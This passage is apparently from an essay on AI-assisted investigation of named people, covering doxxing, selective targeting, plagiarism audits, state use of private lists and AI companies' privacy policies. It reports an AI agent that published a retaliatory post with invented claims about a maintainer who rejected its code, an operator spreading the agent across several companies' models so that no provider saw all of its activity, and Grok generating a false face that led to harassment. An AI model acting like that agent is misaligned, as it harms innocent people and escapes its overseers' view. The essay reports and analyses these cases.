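Here π is the share of the people searched for who have an account to find. T is the share of those people whom the system matches to the right account, and M is the share whom it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of people without an account whom it matches to one anyway. If T is 45%, M is 0.5% and F is 1%, precision is about 99% when everyone has an account. When only one person in a hundred has one, precision falls to about 31%, so roughly two out of three matches are wrong.

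A system that answers only when it is very confident can avoid much of this. Based on another Reddit test, the researchers estimate that such a system could find about 9% of account holders at 90% precision, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find. But a requester who hopes to find something damaging may settle for less confidence.

### How exposure turns into harassment

A file does little harm while it sits on the requester's computer. Suppose someone posts the page about the librarian online, 200,000 people see it, and one in a hundred acts on it. Most of those 2,000 people send her a single message. A few hundred call the school, a dozen order food to her house, and one drives slowly past it. Nearly all of them would say they had only made a comment or a complaint. No one decided how many people would act, and even the person who posted the page can't stop them, because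 others have copied it.

People who join in online harassment often believe they are doing good. For *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* (2021), Alice Marwick interviewed 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine who worked on safety at social media companies. In the pattern Marwick describes, a member of an online community accuses someone of breaking the community's moral rules. Other members then send that person hostile messages, which also shows that they support the rule. A list of someone's faults gives such a community a ready-made accusation.

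Onlookers seem to notice when the total gets out of proportion. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin (2018), in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*, showed 3,377 participants offensive posts followed by critical replies. A reply that participants would have praised on its own looked more like bullying when many others had replied the same way, and they thought worse of the critic because they felt more sympathy for the person under attack.

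The effects on targets are harder to measure, since people who have been driven offline are difficult to study. In *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*, Peter Snyder and colleagues (2017) tracked targets' social media accounts instead. They searched 1.7 million text files from three sites where people often post personal details and found that about 0.3%, or roughly 5,000, were doxxing files. Accounts listed in these files were more likely to close than typical accounts. Justice and revenge were the reasons posters gave most often. The study could not measure lost jobs or sleepless nights, but fewer victims closed or restricted their accounts after social networks improved their protections against abuse. Some of the harm can therefore be prevented after publication, which slightly weakens the case for stopping every file at the start.

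### Immigration officers and people who commented on Charlie Kirk

In 2025 activists on opposite sides of American politics published lists of people they wanted to expose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers had been making arrests in masks. In August Politico reported that Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, and a group of volunteers had identified at least 20 of the officers. The group used AI to guess what the covered part of a face looked like, then searched for similar photographs. The searches often produced the wrong person, so volunteers checked the results.

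Skinner's supporters say that an officer who uses force for the government should be identifiable, since people can't complain about an officer they can't name. Officials reply that publishing names puts officers and their families in danger. In June 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill to make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation.

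The other campaign began after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025. An anonymous website, at first called Expose Charlie's Murderers, asked the public to report people who had celebrated his death. It claimed to have received tens of thousands of submissions and promised a database searchable by place and industry. Vice President JD Vance encouraged people to contact the employers of anyone celebrating. Reuters later counted more than 600 people whom employers or other institutions had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise punished over comments about Kirk. Some had praised the killing, while others had only criticised Kirk's views. The website's early entries included the Canadian journalist Rachel Gilmore, who had not celebrated the killing but had written of fearing that some of Kirk's supporters would retaliate.

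Strangers also turned on people who had nothing to do with either dispute. In Elkhorn, Wisconsin, they blamed an elementary school administrator for a post about Kirk that someone else had written. In January 2026, after an ICE officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, people asked the chatbot Grok to remove the officer's mask from an image. Grok generated a face that was not the officer's. A name began to circulate with the image, and internet users attacked at least two men who shared that name, neither of whom was the officer.

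The case for exposing the officers is stronger than for the Kirk commenters because the officers hold public power. But the evidence about the officers was weaker, since it began with an AI-generated guess at a hidden face. Many of the commenters had posted under their own names, so a screenshot could prove what they had said, though most were private people. AI also mattered less to the Kirk list because the public did the searching, but an assistant could now do much of that work for one person. A rule that the assistant must refuse would stop it from building either list. Supporters of the rule see this as an advantage because the assistant would not have to decide whose cause was good enough.

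### An AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh shows how little a person now has to do to start such an attack. Shambaugh had turned down the agent's code partly because his project requires a human who understands each contribution. He had also set the task aside for new programmers to learn on. The agent used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy. It speculated that he was insecure and guarding a "little fiefdom" and, according to Shambaugh, presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed "Research is weaponizable" among the things it had learned.

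Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his case but expected it would work today against the right person. He wondered what an agent could do to someone who really had an affair to hide, and whether an employer's AI system would one day find the post and reject him over it. The agent published an apology, but the original attack stayed online.

The agent's operator later said, in an anonymous statement that Shambaugh published, that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to answer without asking. After complaints about the attack, the operator told it only to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the post appeared. The operator had also switched between models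 from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down, and they described it as a "scientific programming God". They contained no obvious trick for getting round a model's safeguards, and even prohibited leaking private information. The agent didn't need private information to write its post, because Shambaugh's contributions were public. A rule that protects only secrets would have allowed everything in the post except what the agent made up.

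Nobody has confirmed the operator's story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned early on that a human might have been posing as an agent. After reviewing the evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an AI. Which of these happened matters for judging how dangerous agents are, but it matters less to the next target, since a person who wants such a post can now get one with a few short messages.

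On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica added to the false record by running a story about the attack with made-up quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made them up because his site blocks AI tools from reading it. According to 404 Media, Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase for Shambaugh's words. Ars Technica retracted the story and apologised, and later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Edwards was not trying to hurt Shambaugh, and Shambaugh caught the error quickly because he was already following the coverage, as the librarian probably would not have been.

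### What doxxing laws forbid

Since January 2024, Illinois has let people sue anyone who deliberately publishes their personal information without consent and with intent to harm or harass them. The publisher must also have known, or recklessly ignored, that death, injury or stalking was reasonably likely to follow. The victim must have suffered a serious effect, such as fear of injury or major disruption to their life. California has allowed similar lawsuits since 2025.

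Other countries have made doxxing a crime. Since 2024, Dutch law has banned obtaining or sharing personal details to intimidate someone, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Australia passed a law the same year against publishing personal data online in a menacing or harassing way. The maximum sentence there is six years, or seven if the offender targets people for a characteristic such as race or religion.

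None of these laws would stop the donor from having the president's papers checked. Most would not apply to the file on the librarian until somebody published it, although the Dutch law could apply sooner if the requester had collected her details to frighten her. AI companies can set stricter privacy rules. Supporters of refusal want the companies to act while the assistant is still compiling the file, because one refusal can still stop it then. After publication, the librarian would have to deal with thousands of strangers.

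## The case against checking only chosen targets

Some people would let the assistant read all 80 of the president's papers, and let the donor publish the results, if the donor were willing to check other presidents too. They object to singling out one person. They claim that choosing a target out of enmity can wrong that person even when every finding is true. More accurate software would not satisfy them, because they already accept that the president copied.

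Robert Jackson gave the best-known version of this argument in a speech to federal prosecutors in April 1940, when he was US Attorney General. He said that because prosecutors can't pursue every offence, they should select the cases where the offence is most flagrant, the public harm greatest and the proof most certain. Jackson (1940) thought their most dangerous power was to choose people rather than cases. The law books contain so many crimes that a prosecutor can probably find at least a technical violation by almost anyone. The job then becomes "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to pin on him.

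Both sides of American politics have used the speech. Antonin Scalia, a conservative Supreme Court justice, quoted it in a 1988 dissent against the law that let an independent counsel investigate a former Reagan official. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) contrasts it with a Justice Department whose leaders, the author believes, act on "political, personalized animus".

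Scholars also have to follow many rules. An assistant could check the president's papers for copied text, duplicated images, wrong statistics, missing citations and undisclosed funding. If each paper has a 1% chance of a minor lapse of each kind, and the lapses are independent, then eighty papers and five kinds of fault give 400 chances, and the probability of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. A donor looking for a lapse would almost certainly find one, and it would be poor evidence that the president is worse than other scholars.

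The prosecutors Jackson described at least had to choose their cases, because their time was limited. A donor who paid someone to review one person's career by hand had a similar excuse for stopping there. If an assistant can review a second person's career for a few dollars, the donor needs another reason not to check it.

### Which choices are objectionable

The objection is to how targets are chosen, not simply to incomplete coverage, since nearly every audit leaves somebody out. A tax office that audits one return in a hundred at random treats taxpayers fairly because they all run the same risk. It is also fair to follow the evidence. Emilia Șercan looked for Romanian officials whose jobs could hardly have left time for a doctorate, and Sholto David went from researchers with suspicious papers to their frequent co-authors. Both chose people for reasons related to the offence. If the donor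 chose the president out of anger over an admissions decision, that reason has nothing to do with plagiarism.

One way to test a choice is to ask whether the requester's stated reason would still lead to the same person if the requester had no feelings about them. A student newspaper might check its university's president because presidents enforce the plagiarism rules, and that reason would apply equally to a president the students liked. The donor's anger would be a reason to check only a president who had angered the donor. Many requesters have mixed motives, though, and an angry donor may also sincerely believe that presidents should obey their own rules.

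Opposition research is a partial exception. American Bridge's first public files covered only Republicans, but Republicans investigate Democrats, so voters can hear about both. Nobody has a similar incentive to investigate the presidents the donor ignores.

### Yick Wo and Armstrong

The classic American case on unequal enforcement is Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886). San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get the consent of its board of supervisors. The city had about 320 laundries. About 310 were in wooden buildings, and about 240 had Chinese owners. Yick Wo had run his laundry for 22 years, and the fire wardens and the health officer had approved the premises. The board turned down Yick Wo and 200 other Chinese applicants but approved all but one of the remaining applications. The authorities arrested more than 150 Chinese launderers and left alone the roughly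 80 laundries with non-Chinese owners.

The Supreme Court ordered Yick Wo's release from jail. Justice Stanley Matthews wrote in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that a law can be fair on its face and still deny people equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

The president did copy, and so has a weaker complaint than Yick Wo, who had met every safety requirement and lacked only a permission that the board withheld out of hostility to Chinese people. United States v. Armstrong (1996) is a closer comparison, because a defendant can claim selective prosecution without claiming innocence. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had charged several Black men with crack cocaine offences. Defence lawyers asked to see the prosecutors' records, pointing out that the defendant was Black in all 24 similar drug cases that the local federal public defender had closed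 in 1991.

The Supreme Court ruled against them. *Constitutional Law* (Stojanovic, 1997) summarises the decision as requiring defendants who want such records to first produce evidence that prosecutors treated people in a similar situation differently. The list of 24 cases was not enough because it identified nobody of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. To win the claim itself, a defendant must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. Lawyers continued to argue about how strong that proof must be. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Smith v USA Petition for Writ of Certiorari* complained that one appeals court had demanded "clear and convincing evidence" when other courts accepted a lower standard.

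Both parts of this test could be applied to the donor's audit. To show the effect, the president would need to find other presidents with similar faults whom nobody had pursued. To show the purpose, the president would need evidence of why the donor requested the audit. But a court would not apply the test to the donor, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids any "state" to deny equal protection, and the Fifth Amendment, which covers federal prosecutors, also restrains only government. A public university would have to respect equal protection if it punished the president, but a private donor may check only Democrats, only Republicans or only one enemy.

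This difference makes sense because governments can imprison people and are supposed to act for everyone. Also, if private citizens had to investigate all comparable people before criticising one, they would hardly criticise anyone. So people who think the donor is acting wrongly can ask the questions courts ask, but they also need a moral argument.

### Whether the guilty can complain

Philosophers had a version of this dispute in the 1980s over the death penalty. Critics said that American courts imposed it arbitrarily and spared many murderers whose crimes were just as bad. Ernest van den Haag replied in *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986) that guilt is personal, so a murderer who deserves execution still deserves it when other murderers escape it. He argued that their escape might be unjust, but not to the murderer who is executed.

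On van den Haag's view, the president has no grounds for complaint. The people whose words the president copied deserve credit whether or not other presidents have copied too. The view also avoids the unattractive option of treating everyone equally by excusing them all. If 20 presidents have plagiarized without consequence, ignoring one more only adds to the number of authors who never get credit.

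Stephen Nathanson had argued the opposite in *Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985). In one of his examples, a teacher warns the class that anyone who plagiarises will fail. Three students plagiarise, but the teacher fails only one, out of sympathy for the other two. The student who failed had cheated and been warned, yet Nathanson thinks the teacher acted unjustly.

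The two arguments are partly about different things, since van den Haag asks what a person deserves and Nathanson asks how an authority has treated that person compared with others. It seems the president could deserve a penalty and still have a fair complaint if the trustees know that several professors copied as much but punish only the president.

Nathanson's argument is harder to use against the donor. The teacher in his example knows about all three students and has the power to fail them, whereas the donor may know nothing about other presidents and can't punish anyone. But the donor controls what the trustees see. By checking only one president, the donor gives them ten copied passages and no way to tell whether ten is a lot. If the average for comparable presidents is also ten, a university that usually handles such cases with a published correction should probably do the same here.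 If the average is one, the president's complaint about being singled out is much weaker, even if the donor acted from spite.

Van den Haag therefore seems right that the unfairness is no reason to ignore a true finding, and Nathanson seems right that it can be a reason to change the penalty. Neither conclusion requires the assistant to refuse, but both give the trustees a reason to want more checking.

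### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

A related debate concerns who is entitled to blame someone. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen argued that people can lose the right to condemn a wrong because they have done something similar themselves, even though the act is still wrong. If the donor's own dissertation contains copied passages, the president could fairly answer that the donor is in no position to complain.

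Suppose instead that the donor has never copied anything but would excuse the same passages in a friendly president's work. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller (2018) argue that hypocrites are disposed to blame others for things they would excuse in themselves, without a good reason for the difference. They argue that hypocrites thereby reject the moral equality of persons, which gives people the right to blame one another. This reasoning seems to cover the donor too, who treats two presidents unequally for no good reason.

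Patrick Todd instead argues in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) that people lack standing to blame when they are not really committed to the value they appeal to. On this account, a donor who doesn't care about plagiarism and only finds the accusation useful would lack standing, even if the donor had no friend to excuse for the same offense.

These arguments are stronger objections to the donor's indignation than to the search. The donor could give the list to a scholar whose work the president copied, and that scholar could rightly be angry. Macalester Bell, in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013), doubts that hypocrisy removes the right to blame, since a hypocrite's criticism can still be accurate and give its target a reason to improve. At most, then, the literature on standing justifies an assistant in declining to write the donor's outraged letter while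 still listing the copied passages.

### When the state chooses the targets

A government that asks for an audit can also punish the target. Court records from 2025 show how US officials used private lists to choose foreign students for investigation.

In early March 2025, leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official there, to review names on Canary Mission, a website he had not heard of. The site listed more than 5,000 people whom its operators accused of promoting hatred of the US, Israel and Jews. Hatch's office also took names from Betar U.S., a Zionist group, and from senior officials. Managers moved analysts from counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other units into a "Tiger Team" to get through the names quickly. The analysts usually wrote a report on everyone they reviewed, but this time they did so only for people who had taken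 part in protests, fewer than 5% of the total.

These facts come from Young (2025), *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, a Boston federal judge's decision after a nine-day trial. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association had sued the government over its treatment of noncitizens who supported the Palestinians. The analysts had started with the names, as Jackson feared, and Hatch testified that they were looking for violations of US law, including violence and incitement.

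The analysts' reports went to another DHS division, which referred people to the State Department. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026), one side's account of the evidence, the referral letters repeated unverified accusations as fact, and the official in charge approved every referral that reached him. One referral concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article criticising the university's president. A State Department memo recommended revoking her visa but acknowledged that DHS had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for a terrorist organisation. John Armstrong, who approved the revocation, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin.

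Officials could easily find legal grounds, because the law allows them to revoke a visa at any time at their discretion. Another provision lets the Secretary of State seek a noncitizen's deportation on foreign policy grounds, and Young found that officials had used it only a handful of times before 2025. Armstrong testified that mistakes in this work can be deadly, and gave the September 11 attacks and the Boston Marathon bombing as examples.

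In September 2025 Young ruled that officials had set out to frighten noncitizens out of speaking, in violation of the First Amendment. He made no finding about whether Canary Mission's accusations were true. In one respect this was worse than selective enforcement of a real rule, because much of what officials punished was lawful speech. It also affected people who had not been arrested. Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor and permanent resident, stopped attending protests and gave up research projects related to Palestine, according to the AAUP.

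There is less evidence about AI. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* summarises a March 2025 Axios report that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas. In the UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three unions allege that the government has used AI to help review tens of thousands of accounts, but their source is the Axios report. Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* seeks the government's own records. The trial in Boston established that officials used private lists, but it is still unclear how much AI then helped them choose people.

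In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but did not grant the injunction that the professors wanted. He also imposed a "sanction" to protect the associations' members from retaliation, but the appeals court put it on hold in April. The government denies that it ever had such a policy, so the professors fear that setting it aside will change little. Both sides have appealed. *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, from the professors' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists the case as awaiting a date for oral argument. In August 2026 another federal judge, Noël Wise, held that policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

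Conservative groups faced a milder form of this treatment under President Barack Obama. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service had given applications for tax-exempt status extra scrutiny if the group's name included terms such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots". Some groups waited years for an answer. The inspector general later found that staff had also used left-wing terms, including "Progressive" and "Occupy". The staff were enforcing real limits on political activity, so this is closer to selective enforcement than the students' cases are.

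Canary Mission's operators are free to choose whom they list, just as the donor is free to single out the president. Officials don't have that freedom, but they can get much the same result by adopting someone else's list. An assistant that helps a private group compile such a list may therefore be helping a government choose its targets.

### Checking everyone by one method

The donor could answer the charge of unfairness by having the assistant check 20 other presidents in the same way. Scientists have tried something similar with published papers, and they have had problems too.

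Statcheck is a program that recalculates the p-values in psychology papers. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran Statcheck on papers from eight journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2016). About half of the papers with suitable results had at least one p-value that did not match the other numbers, and about one in eight had a mismatch that might have changed a conclusion. Someone who audited a single psychologist and found a wrong p-value would therefore have found a very common error.

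In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a researcher at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and posted the results on PubPeer, including those for papers with no apparent errors. No author could claim that Hartgerink had singled them out, but many were still upset. PubPeer is best known for accusations, and authors learned of the reports only after they were public. The German Psychological Society complained about the damage to researchers' reputations.

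Even when software screens every paper, people may still choose targets afterwards. The Problematic Paper Screener, which Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues launched in 2021, searches the scientific literature for signs of fabricated or copied work. These include "tortured phrases", strange synonyms that paraphrasing software produces, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. The search treats all papers alike, but people then have to read the flagged ones. There are far too many to read them all, so a volunteer with a grudge could start with an enemy's papers.

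Newer projects use language models, which can look for many more kinds of error. Volunteers started the Black Spatula Project after a much-publicised study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils was found to contain a multiplication error. They had checked about 500 papers by March 2025 and contacted authors privately instead of publishing the errors. Another project, YesNoError, had checked more than 37,000 papers and listed flawed ones on its website, often before anyone had verified the findings. Gibney (2025) reported in *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* that YesNoError planned to let holders of its cryptocurrency decide which papers to check first.

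Checking only chosen targets would give up much of the fairness of checking everyone. A company facing a lawsuit could pay to have the software check papers by the scientists testifying against it, while its own scientists' papers might not be checked until after the trial. Each paper would get the same test, but people with money would decide whose mistakes came out in time to matter. Checking papers in random order would avoid this problem. Similarly, *To Err Is Human* ran its checker on a random sample of machine learning papers.

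### The cost of checking everyone

Checking everyone also hurts people who had no part in the original quarrel. In the earlier example, only eight of the 40 passages the assistant flagged were plagiarism. If it did equally badly on 20 more presidents and the donor published everything, those presidents would face 640 false accusations. Properly checking all 800 flagged passages, at 15 minutes each, would take 200 hours.

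The US government did something like this to foreign students in 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran students' names through a national crime database, sent the matches to the State Department, and then terminated students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. At a hearing that April, recorded in *Patel v. Lyons Evidentiary Hearing* (2025), the judge described a list of the people in one email and an instruction in another to "get rid of them all". Thousands of students lost their status because of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Policy Draws New Court Challenge* (2025). ICE used the same method for all the students and did not need to dislike any particular one, but officials had already chosen foreign students as the group to check, and nobody looked carefully enough at the matches.

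Checking everyone can make matters worse when the material is private or personal. The unions suing the State Department allege that the government's systems can process the online activity of all 55 million US visa holders. Someone who objects to officials reading one student's posts would probably also object to them reading everyone's.

Supporters of equal checking reply that a comparison doesn't have to expose anyone. The assistant could check a random sample of 20 presidents, have a scholar review the passages without seeing the names, and report only the average. The donor would learn whether the president was unusual, and the other 20 would not be named in the press. Journals can also check papers before publication, when authors can still correct mistakes privately. *Psychological Science* began using statcheck this way in 2016.

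Jackson gave another reply in 1949, as a Supreme Court justice. In Railway Express Agency v. New York, he wrote that the best practical protection against unreasonable government is to make officials apply to everyone the rules they want to impose on a few. Officials who can pick out a few people avoid the anger that a general rule would cause. By the same reasoning, if donors, trustees and professors all faced the plagiarism check that the president faces, they would probably insist on a sensible definition of plagiarism and a human review of each finding. The psychologists who protested about statcheck were numerous and had professional societies to speak for them. But foreign students can't vote, so officials may face little opposition even if they check all of them.

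## The case for helping under conditions

A fourth group would run the plagiarism check for the donor and refuse to look up the librarian's address. They would judge the requests in between by the target's public role, the kind of information, and what the requester will do with it.

Supporters of helping under conditions think every simpler rule gets some easy case wrong. An assistant that helps with anything public will give strangers the file on the librarian. An assistant that refuses to look for any named person's faults would have refused Emilia Șercan when she wanted to check a minister's thesis. An assistant that insists on equal checking might have told her to read 20 other ministers' theses first. Avoiding these mistakes means drawing lines, some of which are hard to draw.

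### Who has a public role

American libel law has a well-developed version of the public-role test. Since New York Times v. Sullivan in 1964, public officials who sue over a false statement about their official conduct have had to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Private people can win more easily. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court justified the difference on the grounds that public figures can usually get the press to carry their reply and that most chose a position that invites scrutiny. Both reasons apply to the university president, and neither applies to the librarian.

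Junior officials are harder to classify. In Rosenblatt v. Baer (1966), the Court considered the former supervisor of a county ski area in New Hampshire, who had sued over a newspaper column about its finances. It sent the case back to the state courts, but suggested that "public official" covers at least those who have, or appear to have, substantial responsibility for government affairs. Most clerks don't fit that description, but a clerk who decides housing applications has great power over the applicants. The masked immigration officers whom activists tried to identify were not senior either. One solution is to limit the audit to the official's work. An applicant could ask an assistant to look for a pattern in the clerk's published decisions, but not to go through the clerk's personal photographs.

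Other people are famous only briefly. In 1910, at age 11, William James Sidis lectured to Harvard mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies, and newspapers across the country wrote about him. He later took clerical jobs and avoided publicity. In 1937 The New Yorker tracked him down and described his rented room and his collection of streetcar transfers. Sidis sued for invasion of privacy. In 1940 a federal appeals court called the article "merciless" but ruled for the magazine because the public still had an interest in what had become of him.

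The European Union's highest court was more protective in 2014. Searches for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay debts. The court held that people can ask a search engine to drop such links from the results for their name, unless their role in public life justifies keeping them. The newspaper could leave the notices on its site, so the ruling restored some practical obscurity without erasing the record. An assistant could treat someone who went viral for a rude remark similarly, by checking claims about the remark but not searching the previous 20 years of their life.

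A public figure's youth is a hard case because even a president had no public role at 17. An assistant could leave out what people did as minors unless it was a serious crime or they have since made claims about it. For example, if a candidate boasts to voters about winning a school debating prize, voters have a reason to check whether the candidate won it.

### What the information is for

On this view, information about someone in a public role is relevant only if it bears on how they do the job or on something they have told the public. A university president's papers are relevant because universities hire and promote scholars on their publications, but the president's home address and children's school are not. Money and health are sometimes relevant. George Santos's loans to his campaign were relevant because candidates must disclose their finances, and a mayor's illness is relevant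 if it keeps the mayor from working.

The intended use can change the answer even for the same target and material. One person might want the president's public calendar to ask a question at an open lecture, and another to wait in the car park afterwards. The assistant usually has only the requester's word for the purpose, and a liar will give a good reason. What someone asks for can be better evidence than the reason they give, as when someone who claims to be preparing a plagiarism complaint asks for the president's car registration.

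### OpenAI's privacy rule

The Model Spec of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes how the company wants its models to behave. A new version, issued on October 29, 2026, groups the guidance under five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. The people affected seem to include the target of an audit, though the guidance is too general to settle a particular request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He reported that OpenAI had kept its most serious prohibitions, which it calls red lines, and put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information.

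In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made privacy a "root" rule, which neither users nor app developers can override. Models must not give out people's private or sensitive details, even when those details are already on the web. OpenAI thus rejected the argument that whatever is public is fair to collect. It added that what counts as private depends partly on context, much as Helen Nissenbaum argues.

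For public figures, models should give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the phone number and email address of the mayor of Toronto. The model should give the contact details for the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. If the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer the office's details instead.

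In another example, a user who wants to discuss a business partnership with a company called Acme asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should leave out the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as wrong, along with a reply in which the model sets out to collect names from LinkedIn, guess email addresses and look up homes on a map of Chicago properties. Such maps are public, so OpenAI seems to object to compiling public information about people as well as to giving out secret data.

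Both examples are mainly about contact details and account numbers, and neither involves a user looking for wrongdoing. The rule fits that kind of search badly, because news that the president plagiarised would harm the president. OpenAI presumably had stalking and fraud in mind, but a cautious model could take "unlikely to cause harm" literally and share flattering facts about powerful people while withholding damaging ones.

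The 2025 text also leaves little room for a test based on intended use. OpenAI allowed no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, so a reporter who asks for the mayor's mobile number should get the same answer as a stalker. Models should refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, but should never ask about intent to decide whether to help. A donor who gives no reason therefore gets the benefit of the doubt, but one who mentions blackmail should be refused. Politics is a partial exception because, as OpenAI noted, its separate usage policies prohibited political campaigning. That could rule out a campaign's research on a rival even if a voter could ask for the same search.

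OpenAI's red lines cover the worst uses. The company pledged that its models should never facilitate severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. It also ruled out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or to erode participation in civic life. These pledges seem to forbid helping officials compile files on thousands of foreign students because of their protests. They apply less clearly to a private group whose list the officials later adopt. A request for one student's posts doesn't look like mass surveillance, even if it follows thousands of similar requests.

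### When the user supplies the file

OpenAI's privacy rule has a large exception for limited requests to transform or analyse material that the user has directly provided. Models should carry out these requests even if they would normally have to withhold the result. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, which the model should produce. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds very little risk.

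OpenAI's reasoning seems right for a translation or a spreadsheet, but much less so for an audit. Suppose someone downloads ten years of the librarian's forum posts, the newspaper report of her arrest and her sister's wedding website, uploads them all, and asks for everything embarrassing in order of date. Each line of the answer would come from the user's own files, but the answer would reduce thousands of pages that nobody would read to one page that anyone can. The reasoning doesn't account for the difference Justice Stevens saw between scattered records and a summary of them.

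Under the exception, a model still may not use a title or link from the user to fetch more restricted material, and it should not infer missing parts of what the user supplied. The rule against inference might stop it from working out the librarian's address from the backgrounds of her photographs. OpenAI also said it may take precautions outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to judge. None of this clearly prevents a model from listing the faults in an archive that a user has collected by hand or with another program. The privacy rule therefore mostly restricts people who ask the assistant to do the collecting.

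Removing the exception would hurt people with good reasons to use it. Someone leaving an abusive partner may need to give a court a timeline of two years of threatening messages, and a journalist may have 10,000 leaked emails to read. Under a narrower rule, the assistant could treat a search for faults across one private person's archive as if it had collected the archive itself, unless the user took part in the conversations or has a duty to review them. The assistant would often have to take the user's word that one of these conditions applies, but it could still help with the threatening messages because the user received them.

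### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and access to information among the values Claude should weigh. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for the whole group. Few of a thousand people who want a university president's papers checked could do much damage with an accurate answer, but a handful of a thousand who want a librarian's address, arrest record and relatives could do a great deal. This approach can handle requests nobody foresaw, but the donor can't easily predict the answer.

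Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, prohibits users from tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or when the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. This resembles a newspaper's public-interest test, except that Google decides whether to apply it. The acceptable use policy that xAI, Grok's developer, put into effect in January 2025 is much shorter. It requires users to obey the law and not violate anyone's privacy, and leaves most of the judgement to them.

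### Standards in journalism and universities

Reporters already have rules for investigating named people. Most British newspapers follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which lets editors override some of its protections, including privacy, when publication serves the public interest. This can include exposing crime or serious impropriety, or correcting a claim that has misled the public. Editors must be able to show that they reasonably believed publication was proportionate to that interest, and explain how they reached that decision at the time.

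The British rules are stricter about how reporters obtain information. In 2011 the Press Complaints Commission, then the newspapers' regulator, ruled against the Daily Telegraph for sending reporters posing as constituents to secretly record Liberal Democrat ministers. The commission found that the paper had too little evidence beforehand to justify the deception, and it objected to such fishing expeditions. The donor's audit is also a fishing expedition, but it needs no deception because the president published the papers, so a British editor could probably approve it.

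Journalists also give people they accuse of wrongdoing a chance to respond. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to do this, and reminds them that legal access to information does not by itself justify publishing it. An assistant could end its report on the president with a list of questions for the president to answer, but it couldn't make the donor send them. An editor who skips this step may have to answer to a regulator or a court, while a private donor usually answers to nobody unless the president sues.

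Universities handle accusations more quietly. Under the US rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, a university first holds an inquiry to see whether a full investigation is justified. As far as possible, it must reveal the accused person's identity only to people who need to know it. The accused can comment on the draft report, and if the university finds no misconduct, it must make reasonable efforts to restore the person's reputation.

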